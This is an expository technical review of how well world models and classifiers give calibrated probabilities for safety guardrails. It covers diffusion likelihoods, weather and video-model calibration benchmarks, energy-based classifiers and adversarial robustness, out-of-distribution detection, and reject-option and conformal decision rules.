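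The likelihood can also be wrong when the score-matching loss is low, because a low loss doesn't guarantee that the probability flow's distribution is close to the true one (*Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, 2022). Training on this likelihood directly would address that, but it requires solving the flow's equation at every training step, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation for large models (*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, 2021).

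The negative log-likelihood is an energy with β = 1, so a diffusion model can supply energies with a meaningful scale, which a JEPA can't. To get these energies faster, a designer can have the network output one energy for each noisy input and take the score from its slope, as OuYang and colleagues did. In 2025, Michal Balcerak and colleagues proposed Energy Matching, which uses a single energy function for the whole path from noise to data. Two particular futures can be compared quickly using such energies, but finding the probability of an event still takes sampling.

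### Weather forecasts

Weather is a good test of sampled probabilities because forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened. They run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ in their random noise or starting conditions. If the ensemble is calibrated, the actual weather behaves like one more member. With 50 members, the observed temperature should be equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking from coldest to hottest. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to the typical error of its average should also be close to 1. A ratio below 1 means the forecasts are too confident.

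*GenCast* (2023) describes a Google DeepMind diffusion model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. The model's spread-to-error ratio was close to 1 from the second or third day. Its rankings were generally very even starting one to three days ahead, and in most cases more even than those of ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble. At shorter lead times GenCast's spread was too wide, but the paper attributes this to the test, which treats an uncertain estimate of the weather as exact.

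Diffusion models aren't automatically calibrated. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) tested five-member ensemble forecasts from StormCast, a diffusion model for storms, and found too little spread. The paper suggests including uncertainty about the starting conditions. StormCast's noise produces a range of forecasts from a given state of the atmosphere, but forecasters don't know that state exactly.

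Diffusion isn't necessary for calibration either. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang and Alexe (2024) train an ensemble model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts directly on the continuous ranked probability score. They adjust the score because the version that is unbiased for small ensembles has no penalty when one of two members matches the observation exactly, however far off the other is. The model beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast times in the medium range.

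A forecast can have evenly spread rankings without being good. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, prove that a forecaster who ignores the present and draws from past outcomes also gets evenly spread rankings on average, much like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. GenCast does much better than such a forecaster, since its forecasts were more skillful than those of ENS on about 97% of 1,320 targets.

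### Do video models get the odds right?

Liu and colleagues applied the ranking test to eleven video world models, most of them diffusion models. They gave each model up to two seconds of video from each of 200 situations recorded by cars in US cities, and had it generate 16 futures for each situation. They passed the real video through each model's own compression so that it had the same distortions as the generated video. They then used the same program to measure quantities such as the gap to the car ahead in both.

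If a model's probabilities were correct, the real value would fall outside the range of its 16 samples in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases. This happened in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and 61% for the worst. In one case, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 samples. The average distance between two samples was only 0.36 to 0.79 times the average distance from a sample to reality. With correct probabilities, the ratio would be 1.

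Nine of the eleven models still predicted better than a forecaster who ignores the situation, so their samples were informative, though too confident. Larger models weren't consistently better. Orbis 2, with 1 billion parameters, beat models with 16 and 22 billion. The largest systematic errors were in the motion of the car carrying the camera. In five models these errors reached their full size within 0.8 seconds, which suggests that the models had the car's speed wrong from the start.

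Two other tests used scenes with known odds. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) had six leading models each generate 32 videos of each of nine scenes. Of the 44 model-scene combinations with enough readable videos, 28 differed significantly from the correct odds. In HappyHorse-1.0's videos, a ball went down each side of a symmetrical fork equally often, but the model did badly on dice. All 32 of Veo 3.1's dice videos showed the same face. With only 32 videos per combination, the test reliably detects only large errors, so the other 16 combinations aren't necessarily calibrated.

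*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven video generators 50 times on each of 25 scenes with known odds. On average, the generators put 31% of the probability on the wrong outcomes, whereas sampling error alone would almost never produce more than about 9%. Doubling the number of videos revealed more of the possible outcomes but hardly made the frequencies more accurate.

They also tried to correct the odds by fine-tuning a model, Wan2.2, on videos of falling pencils, varying the share that fell to the left. With 20% falling left, the model split upright pencils about 68 to 32 between the two sides, the closest any of the mixtures came to even odds. But it gave exactly even odds for a pencil that was already leaning left and should always fall that way. With 80% falling left, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left in about 98% of videos. Training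 changed the overall rate, but the model still didn't adjust the odds correctly to the situation, which a guardrail needs it to do.

Weather models have some advantages that may explain the difference. They train on the same quantities that the tests measure, using a long and fairly complete record of Earth's weather. Video models train on clips that people chose to film and share, so some outcomes are probably far more common in the training data than in reality. The outcome in a clip may also depend on only a few pixels.

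### Confidence in parts of a video

Another approach is to train a second network to estimate the accuracy of the generator's output, leaving the generator unchanged. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network that uses the generator's internal features to estimate the probability that each tiny part of the video is accurate, meaning within a chosen distance of what really happens. They trained it with proper scoring rules. The calibration error was 0.07 on 83 test recordings from a varied set of robot tasks, and 0.10 in 50 trials on a real robot with unfamiliar objects, lighting or attachments. High uncertainty often marked obvious mistakes, such as a carrot appearing from nowhere.

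These probabilities are calibrated, but they measure the accuracy of patches. Suppose a robot breaks one cup in ten and the generated video shows the cup intact. If well calibrated, the confidence for the patches around the cup should be about 90%. But it could also be 90% because of uncertainty about a shadow, so a guardrail can't use it to determine the risk of breakage.

Mei and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee holds only for data like the training data. They also compared their confidence measure with the spread among several generated videos. The correlation with the actual error was 0.42 for the spread and −0.36 for the confidence measure (confidence should fall as error rises). Samples can therefore give a useful warning even when their frequencies are wrong, though generating them takes more computation. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) goes further by separating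 uncertainty due to a vague prompt from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge.

### The cost of rare events

Suppose a guardrail generates N independent videos of what could follow a proposed action, and none shows harm. If the model's probability of harm is p, the chance that all N videos are harmless is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on p of about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The limit is 17% with 16 videos and 6% with 50. An owner who wants a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 videos, all harmless.

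Checking one action in one situation would take 30,000 videos, nearly as many as the 35,200 that Liu and colleagues generated for their entire benchmark. A planner that compares 200 plans would need six million. Safe actions would also often fail the test, because even if the model's probability of harm is half the limit, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 30,000 videos contains harm.

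This computation bounds only the model's own probability. If Veo 3.1 rolled the same face in 30,000 more videos, the test would put the chance of each other face below one in 10,000, when it is really one in six.

A program can sometimes reduce the number of samples by choosing the starting noise. *StressDream* (2026) points out that in a diffusion model without further randomness, the initial noise determines which video comes out. When outcomes vary along a single line, the probability flow preserves their order, so higher starting values give outcomes further to the right. If the model gives disasters at the far right a chance of one in 10,000, they come from starting values more than 3.72 standard deviations above the centre. The program can draw starting values from a bell curve centred on 3.72 and reduce each result's weight according to how much it was oversampled. About half the results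 are then disasters, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need more than two million for the same precision.

In a real video model, the noise has a huge number of dimensions, and harm may come from many separate regions of it. A search that finds one region shows that the model gives harm some probability, but an estimate of that probability based only on that region will be too low. Pu and colleagues tried a simpler method that makes the 50 starting noises differ more from each other. In scenes where they could list the outcomes but not their odds, the share of outcomes that appeared rose from 55% to 64% for one model. The method helps reveal dangers but doesn't correct the learned odds.

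### Guidance, distillation and rewards

Even a model with accurate frequencies can lose them when developers try to make its videos look better. Most video generators use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The program computes one score with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

guided score = score without prompt + g × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

At g = 1 this is the score with the prompt. Suppose a car turns left in 50% of all videos and in 60% of videos that fit the prompt. If guidance simply strengthened this difference, g = 6 would multiply the odds of a left turn by 1.5⁶, or 11.4, so the car would turn left 92% of the time. Real guidance doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it also exaggerates the difference.

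Sadeghi and colleagues varied the guidance for one model, Cosmos3-Super, and generated 32 dice videos at each setting. The last column shows the share of probability on the wrong faces.

| Guidance, g | Videos with a readable result | Distance from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
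| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

The results in the first two rows are compatible with correct odds, because a fair die would typically score just under 0.2 with so few readable rolls. But up to a third of the videos in those rows were unusable. The experiment covers only one scene and one model, so the best setting could be different for others.

Distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slow one in a few steps, but it can remove rare outcomes. Some distillation methods minimize the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes the fast model for generating outcomes the slow one wouldn't, but only mildly for omitting outcomes the slow one would generate. If disasters have a 10% chance and the fast model never generates them, this penalty is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, while the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. In the driving test, the real outcome fell outside all the samples of LTX-2.5,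 a distilled model, in 50% of cases. Distillation may not be the cause, since several models without it did as badly or worse.

The evidence is clearer for training that rewards a model for matching recorded videos. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a falling cloth that touches an object in 60% of possible futures. If the model generates contact with probability p, it matches a random recording with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. The reward is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model to show contact every time. In earlier models trained this way to predict falling objects, single videos became more accurate, but the spread of landing times shrank from 81% of the correct width to 63–74%.

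Their remedy is to penalize a video for matching the model's other videos of the same scene. In the simplest version, if the model shows contact 90% of the time, a video with contact earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, while one without contact earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training therefore makes contact rarer until it reaches 60%. This version is equivalent to training with the Brier score. Li and Chen's full method gives more weight to rare outcomes. It reduced the error in the distribution of landing times by about 10% on three of four video models, compared with the best alternative of a different kind. It also reduced the error in estimates of a robot's success rate by 13%. The gains are modest, but they show that developers can reward a model for correct frequencies with only one recording of each situation.

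### Is the detail worth predicting?

LeCun's objection that generative models predict irrelevant detail applies to diffusion too. The best model of Song and colleagues needed 2.99 bits per color value, down from 3.28 for an earlier diffusion model, which saves about 890 bits per small picture. By comparison, knowing whether a car will turn left or right provides at most one bit of information. Li and Chen, who work on generative models, likewise argue that likelihood training leaves errors in predicted outcomes because the few pixels that decide the outcome contribute so little to the loss.

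In *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction*, Arapin, Singh and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by sampling only part of each frame. One network predicts the next frame directly, along with a map of its uncertainty, and a diffusion model then fills in the uncertain regions. The diffusion model doesn't have to keep regenerating a static wall, but it still has to generate both moving leaves and a cyclist who might swerve, because they are equally uncertain.

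A diffusion model could also generate futures in the representation space of a frozen JEPA encoder instead of in pixels, as a predictor trained with the energy score can. A program could then count how many of the generated representations a classifier labels as harmful. These frequencies would need the same tests as those of the video models.

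## Does training a classifier as an energy model improve its calibration and robustness?

A classifier that labels predicted futures as safe or harmful has only a few labels to normalize over, so its probabilities always sum to one, but they can still be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed training the same network to model its inputs as well, using an energy function. The resulting joint energy-based model (JEM) was better calibrated than an ordinary classifier and harder to fool with small changes to an image. Later experiments suggest these two gains have different causes.

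### The constant that softmax ignores

For each label y, a classifier computes a logit f_y(x), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_y′(x)) over all labels y′

Suppose the logits for a picture are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the constant added to both logits undetermined, like the constant c(x) that made energy thresholds unreliable.

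Grathwohl and colleagues use the constant to define a density over pictures. They start with a joint density for a picture and its label,

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

with a single Z for all pictures and labels. Adding up p(x, y) over the labels gives the density of the picture alone, which corresponds to the energy

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_y(x))

A picture's energy is minus the log-sum-exp of its logits. A picture with logits of 2 and 0 has an energy of −2.13, and one with logits of 7 and 5 has an energy of −7.13. The model therefore gives the second picture e⁵, or about 148, times the density of the first, although their label probabilities are identical. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual softmax formula, so the network's architecture doesn't have to change.

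Training maximizes

ln p(x, y) = ln P(y|x) + ln p(x)

The first term is the usual logarithmic score for the label, which a program can compute exactly, and only the second term involves Z. When Grathwohl and colleagues instead trained on the density of pictures given each label, accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. Under this training, each label has its own unknown normalizing constant, so the energies of different labels have no common scale. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports 49.6% accuracy for an earlier energy model, and Grathwohl and colleagues attribute that weak result to the same problem.

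### Langevin sampling

To increase ln p(x), the program has to sample pictures from the model, as in the free-running phase of a Boltzmann machine. Langevin sampling produces these pictures by repeatedly applying

new x = x − (α/2) · ∂E(x)/∂x + random noise

The slope moves the picture towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling into the nearest minimum. If the noise has variance α and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the samples converge to the model's distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues took only 20 steps per training update. They set α = 2, for which the noise should have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, but they used 0.01. This procedure is closer to a downhill search than to correct sampling, so it trains the density only approximately.

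Twenty steps were enough only because the program stored 10,000 earlier samples and usually started from one of them. Starting from noise every time required at least 80 steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so using 20 steps multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly 20.

Training also diverged regularly. Occasionally a stored sample had such high energy that it affected the weights orders of magnitude more than the other samples did. The researchers then restarted from a saved model, lowered the learning rate or took more steps. New samples almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars, a sign that the sampler wasn't reproducing the model's distribution.

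### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual measure of calibration error, for image classifiers as for language models, is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts n predictions into groups by confidence, the probability given to the chosen label, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m| over all groups m

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m. Suppose a classifier with two labels makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but only 48 are right, or 80%. In the other 40 its confidence is 70%, and 28 are right, which is exactly 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

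### The results of 2019

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, JEM was 92.9% accurate, against 95.8% for a standard classifier. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values during training. Without it, the standard classifier scored 93.6%. On photographs of house numbers, JEM scored 96.7%, and the standard classifier without batch normalization scored 96.6%.

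JEM improved calibration most clearly on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ordinary classifier was 74.2% accurate but highly overconfident, while JEM was 72.2% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration had less room to improve on CIFAR-10, where both classifiers were usually right.

Grathwohl and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. They attacked 300 random CIFAR-10 pictures using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes a picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Each attack used 40 steps and 20 random restarts. They tested two kinds of limit on the changes, one on the largest change to any colour value and the other on the overall size of the change.

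By both measures, JEM withstood larger changes than the ordinary classifier. It did even better when the program applied one or ten Langevin steps to the attacked picture before classifying it, even though the attack could use the gradients of the sampling procedure. But for many sizes of change, JEM was less robust than networks trained on attacked pictures with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training.

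A stronger attack makes the 2019 result look much less impressive. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | 41.1% |
| SADA-JEM | 96.0% | 29.6% |
| LAS-AWP, an adversarial training method | 87.7% | 55.5% |
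| EB-JDAT, which combines both kinds of training | 90.4% | 66.3% |

### More stable versions

JEM++ and SADA-JEM are successors to JEM designed to make training more reliable. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, noticed that when training diverged, the sampler produced pictures with extreme colour values. They limited the size of each sampling step and started the sampler from a rough statistical model of the training pictures instead of from noise. These starting points also let them use batch normalization.

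Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, introduced SADA-JEM, which uses an optimizer that searches for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, and no longer trains the density on cropped and padded pictures. With ten Langevin steps, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0%, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, its best accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 81.3%. However, the same optimizer raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 83.4% on CIFAR-100, so the gaps are wider when both models use it.

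The expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 5.5% for the ordinary classifier, 4.2% for JEM and 2.0% for SADA-JEM. SADA-JEM's new optimizer could account for some of its improvement over JEM. Calibration and robustness need not improve together. Yang and colleagues found that more Langevin steps slightly raised SADA-JEM's accuracy but made the model considerably easier to attack.

### Is adversarial training a kind of energy training?

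Yang and Ji point out that Langevin training without the noise closely resembles adversarial training. Both alternate between changing a picture and changing the network in response. Langevin training searches for a picture with low energy, then adjusts the weights to raise its energy. Adversarial training searches near a real picture for one that the classifier gets wrong, then adjusts the weights to correct the mistake.

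*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) uses this connection to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) found that adding adversarial training to a joint energy model (JEM) made it more stable and robust. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces JEM's Langevin training with a method based on adversarial training.

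Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of robustness by comparing the energies of pictures before and after an attack. The average difference was 10.2 for a standard classifier, 5.9 for JEM and 1.5 for a network with ordinary adversarial training. But this pattern is partly built in, because the energy of a picture with its correct label is minus that label's logit, and attacks typically lower that logit.

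Their experiment with EB-JDAT is more informative, because they added the parts of its training one at a time, starting from JEM++:

| What the training uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of attacked pictures | 88.95% | 62.96% |
| Labels and energies of attacked pictures | 89.84% | 64.69% |
| The same, plus the density of ordinary pictures | 90.37% | 64.61% |

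Ordinary adversarial training provided most of the robustness. Adding the energies of attacked pictures increased it a little and prevented training from collapsing. The density term, JEM's distinctive contribution, improved accuracy on unattacked pictures but did not improve robustness.

### What improves the calibration?

Temperature scaling, which fits a single β to held-out examples, calibrates a classifier with much less computation than training it as an energy model. It divides all the logits by T = 1/β, which leaves the accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that this method was the simplest and often the most effective.

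In the example with 100 predictions, the best-fitting temperature is T = 1.96. It lowers the 95% confidence to 82%, close to the actual accuracy of 80%, but it also lowers the 70% confidence, which was already accurate, to 61%. The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.05. A single temperature can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct one group of predictions and leave another unchanged.

JEM could in principle do better than temperature scaling because it changes the whole network, and it doesn't need held-out examples for calibration. But its improvements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were measured against classifiers without temperature scaling, so they don't show that JEM, with twenty times the computation, improves calibration more than temperature scaling would.

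In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network with and without an energy term, which gives a better idea of the cause. They used 24 small tabular datasets, with at most 2,000 rows each, and five larger ones. Besides Langevin training, they tried energy discrepancy, which avoids sampling during training by comparing each row's energy with the energies of randomly altered copies.

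| Training | ECE, small datasets | ECE, larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.146 | 0.019 |
| Labels and Langevin training | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Labels and energy discrepancy | 0.121 | 0.015 |
| Energy discrepancy alone, with the label as another column | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees | 0.056 | 0.010 |

On the small datasets, every version with an energy term was better calibrated than the network trained on labels alone. On the larger ones, Langevin training made calibration worse and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 82.7%. d'Hondt and colleagues suggest that the energy term acts as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting a small dataset too closely. They trained the networks without early stopping and with few other precautions against overfitting, so a simpler precaution might have helped as much. XGBoost, trained with early stopping,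 was better calibrated than any of the energy models and took a tiny fraction of the computation.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably explain good calibration either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that it improves calibration in a small group of image classifiers, where the average ECE was 0.27 with standard training and 0.09 with adversarial training. Across a broad and varied set, however, adversarial training made calibration worse.

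### Which probability is calibrated?

All these calibration results concern P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, which is normalized over the labels, so Z cancels out. The density p(x) still has an unknown Z. Its energy can show that one picture has 148 times the density of another, and it may help a system notice unfamiliar inputs, but it gives no frequency to check against outcomes.

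JEM is therefore poor evidence for LeCun's proposal to give up normalized probabilities. It still computes label probabilities with softmax and trains them directly with the logarithmic score, and the energy term is an additional training signal. Training with energy discrepancy alone also gave fairly well-calibrated label probabilities, but its loss is lowest when the energies match the distribution of the data, which isn't true of a hinge loss or a JEPA's prediction error. A guardrail built on JEM would use only P(harm|x), regardless of the energy of x.

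### Does it work at scale?

The evidence for better calibration comes from 32-by-32-pixel photographs and tables with at most about 65,000 training rows. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sampling still took too much computation for them to use their method on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Jiang and colleagues used only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and EB-JDAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on those images was 32%. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10.

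Sampling is no longer the obstacle it was. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained an energy model with 609 million parameters to generate ImageNet images of up to 512 by 512 pixels. They used Langevin samples as negative examples and worked with compressed images to reduce computation. The model's images scored better than those of similarly sized standard diffusion models without guidance. But this result is for image generation, and doesn't show that energy training would calibrate a large classifier.

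There may also be less to gain in large models. *Beyond Accuracy* found that more accurate image classifiers tended to be better calibrated, and d'Hondt and colleagues found that the benefit largely disappeared on their larger datasets. A large language model also has an unused constant in its next-token logits that could define an energy for the preceding text, but the model already assigns that text a normalized probability.

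## When can a model refuse safely without probabilities?

A robot may refuse an action for either of two reasons. The predicted risk may be too high, as when one cup in ten breaks under the planned grip. Or the case may be so unfamiliar that the prediction means little, as when someone hands the robot a glass ornament for the first time. Either reason can apply alone, since a robot may be very familiar with a dangerous action, and most unfamiliar things are harmless.

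### Refusing because of the risk

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for refusing when the probabilities are known. Suppose a program has to say whether an action is harmful. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c, which is less than one half, for declining to answer. If p is the probability of harm, the expected penalty is p for answering "safe" and 1 − p for answering "harmful". Declining has the lowest expected penalty when both exceed c, so the program should answer "safe" if p is below c, answer "harmful" if p is above 1 − c, and otherwise decline. With c = 0.2, it answers when p is below 20% or above 80%.

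A guardrail's two possible errors usually differ more in severity. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the guardrail should allow an action only if the probability of an accident, p, is below 0.1%, so that 1,000p is less than 1.

Chow's rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work in which the rule did badly with poor estimates. But the program only has to learn which side of the threshold each case is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. The program can learn the correct side without probabilities if training gives some mistakes more weight than others.

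The hinge loss, for example, produced the same energy gap at a junction where 60% of cars turn left as at one where 99% do. If training counts every right turn four times, turning left gets the lower energy only when the share of cars that turn left, p, exceeds 4(1 − p), which happens when p is above 80%. The model then assigns the lower energy to turning right at the first junction and to turning left at the second, which is enough to apply an 80% threshold.

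An energy function can therefore support refusals based on risk if someone sets the risk limit before training and has examples of harm to train on. An owner who later tightens the limit from 1% to 0.1% would have to retrain the model, whereas with accurate probabilities the owner could just change the limit.

### Energy as a sign of unfamiliarity

Chow's rule gives no protection if the input is so unusual that the estimate of p is meaningless. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with 99% confidence. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking the input's energy instead. This energy is computed from an ordinary classifier's logits, using the same log-sum-exp formula as a joint energy-based classifier.

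In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was about equally confident about a familiar photograph (100%) and a house number (99%), but gave them different energies, −11.19 and −7.11. An energy-based detector refuses any input whose energy is above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures.

At that setting, the energy detector wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar pictures, averaged over six collections, compared with 51% for a detector based on confidence. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on a large set of unrelated photographs, using hinge losses to push the energies of familiar pictures below one margin and those of unfamiliar pictures above another. The error rate fell to 3.3%.

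Liu and colleagues argue that energy works because it aligns with the density of the inputs. Training on labels alone doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't determine the constant added to all the logits, which affects the energy. Fine-tuning's success has a clearer explanation. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, with ideal training, the fine-tuned model's energy is a linear function of the probability that an input came from the familiar data rather than from the unrelated photographs. The most successful energy in these tests is thus a rescaled probability that depends on which unrelated photographs the researchers chose.

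Results on larger problems are worse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. At the same 95% setting, detectors based on logits, including the energy, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. They argue this happens because a network trained to tell trucks from cars never has to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

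Training a network on unfamiliar examples helps it refuse unfamiliar inputs only if the examples resemble those inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then classified bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training on outliers reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, even though a robot should be able to handle such pictures rather than refuse them.

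### Normalized densities fail too

A model of the inputs themselves can fail at this job by assigning higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones, even though a normalized density that is high for ordinary pictures has to be low almost everywhere else. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalizing flow, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Glow needed 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for house numbers, which it had never seen, and fewer bits mean higher density. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the house numbers had an average advantage of about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

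High-dimensional geometry is one reason. Suppose 3,072 numbers each follow a standard bell curve. The density is highest where they are all zero, at e¹⁵³⁶ times its value at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point, because much more of the space is far from it than near it. A blank grey picture could therefore have a very high density and still be unlike anything in the data.

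Some researchers have responded by refusing inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. But Le Lan and Dinh change coordinates in a way that makes the density flat, and every input then passes this test. They can also construct a change of coordinates that reverses the original ranking, so the inputs ranked most normal become those ranked least normal.

Li and colleagues explain that whether an input is more likely to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), which doesn't change with the coordinates, and that a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a variance of 1. If we draw one of each, the true familiar density is lower for the unfamiliar input 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its curve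 centred far to the left, ranks 92% of such pairs correctly because it assigns lower density to larger numbers.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density gives the best possible ranking if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. They fitted a diffusion model to an image classifier's internal features instead of to pixels, and its densities were competitive with leading detectors. But inputs spread evenly in one set of coordinates are spread unevenly in another, so choosing the features amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about such detectors in general.

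The problem remains in 2026. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on 12 pairs of image collections. Each score is the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar picture a lower familiarity score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The likelihood from a diffusion model averaged 0.584. The paper's own method, which combines denoising errors with the sensitivity of the network's internal features, averaged 0.897, but it scored only 0.544 at telling faces from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

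Javid and colleagues also explain why denoising errors can mislead. At LeCun's fork, where cars end up at −4 or +4, a denoiser does best under heavy noise by predicting a position near 0. With noise of standard deviation 10, its average squared error is about 14 for a car on either branch but only about 2 for a car in the divider, where no car goes. If low error is taken as a sign of familiarity, the divider therefore looks more familiar than either branch.

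*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a flow to turn each picture into noise, then tests whether that noise looks like an ordinary random sample. The method strictly controls how often it rejects familiar inputs, but it doesn't limit how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. Normalization doesn't require a model to give low density to the least familiar inputs.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

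Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any score into a decision rule with a guaranteed average error rate. The score can be an energy, a distance or a classifier's output, as long as higher numbers are meant to indicate more danger. Suppose an owner wants the robot to miss at most 5% of harmful actions:

1. The engineers fix the model and the danger score.
2. They collect 99 harmful cases that played no part in training and compute the score of each.
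3. They sort the 99 scores and take the fifth-lowest as the threshold.
4. The robot refuses any new action whose score is at or above the threshold.

To prove this, suppose a new case is harmful and exchangeable with the other 99, so that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The robot misses the case only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the others, which puts it among the lowest five of the 100. The chance of that is 5%, or less if some scores are tied.

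This argument doesn't depend on β or the partition function. Squaring every (positive) energy wouldn't change the robot's decisions, because their ranking would stay the same. An offset that differs between fog and daylight would change the ranking, but the guarantee still holds as long as fog is as common among the 99 cases as in use. A bad score makes the robot refuse more safe actions. Even a random score would satisfy the 5% guarantee, but the robot would refuse about 95% of all actions.

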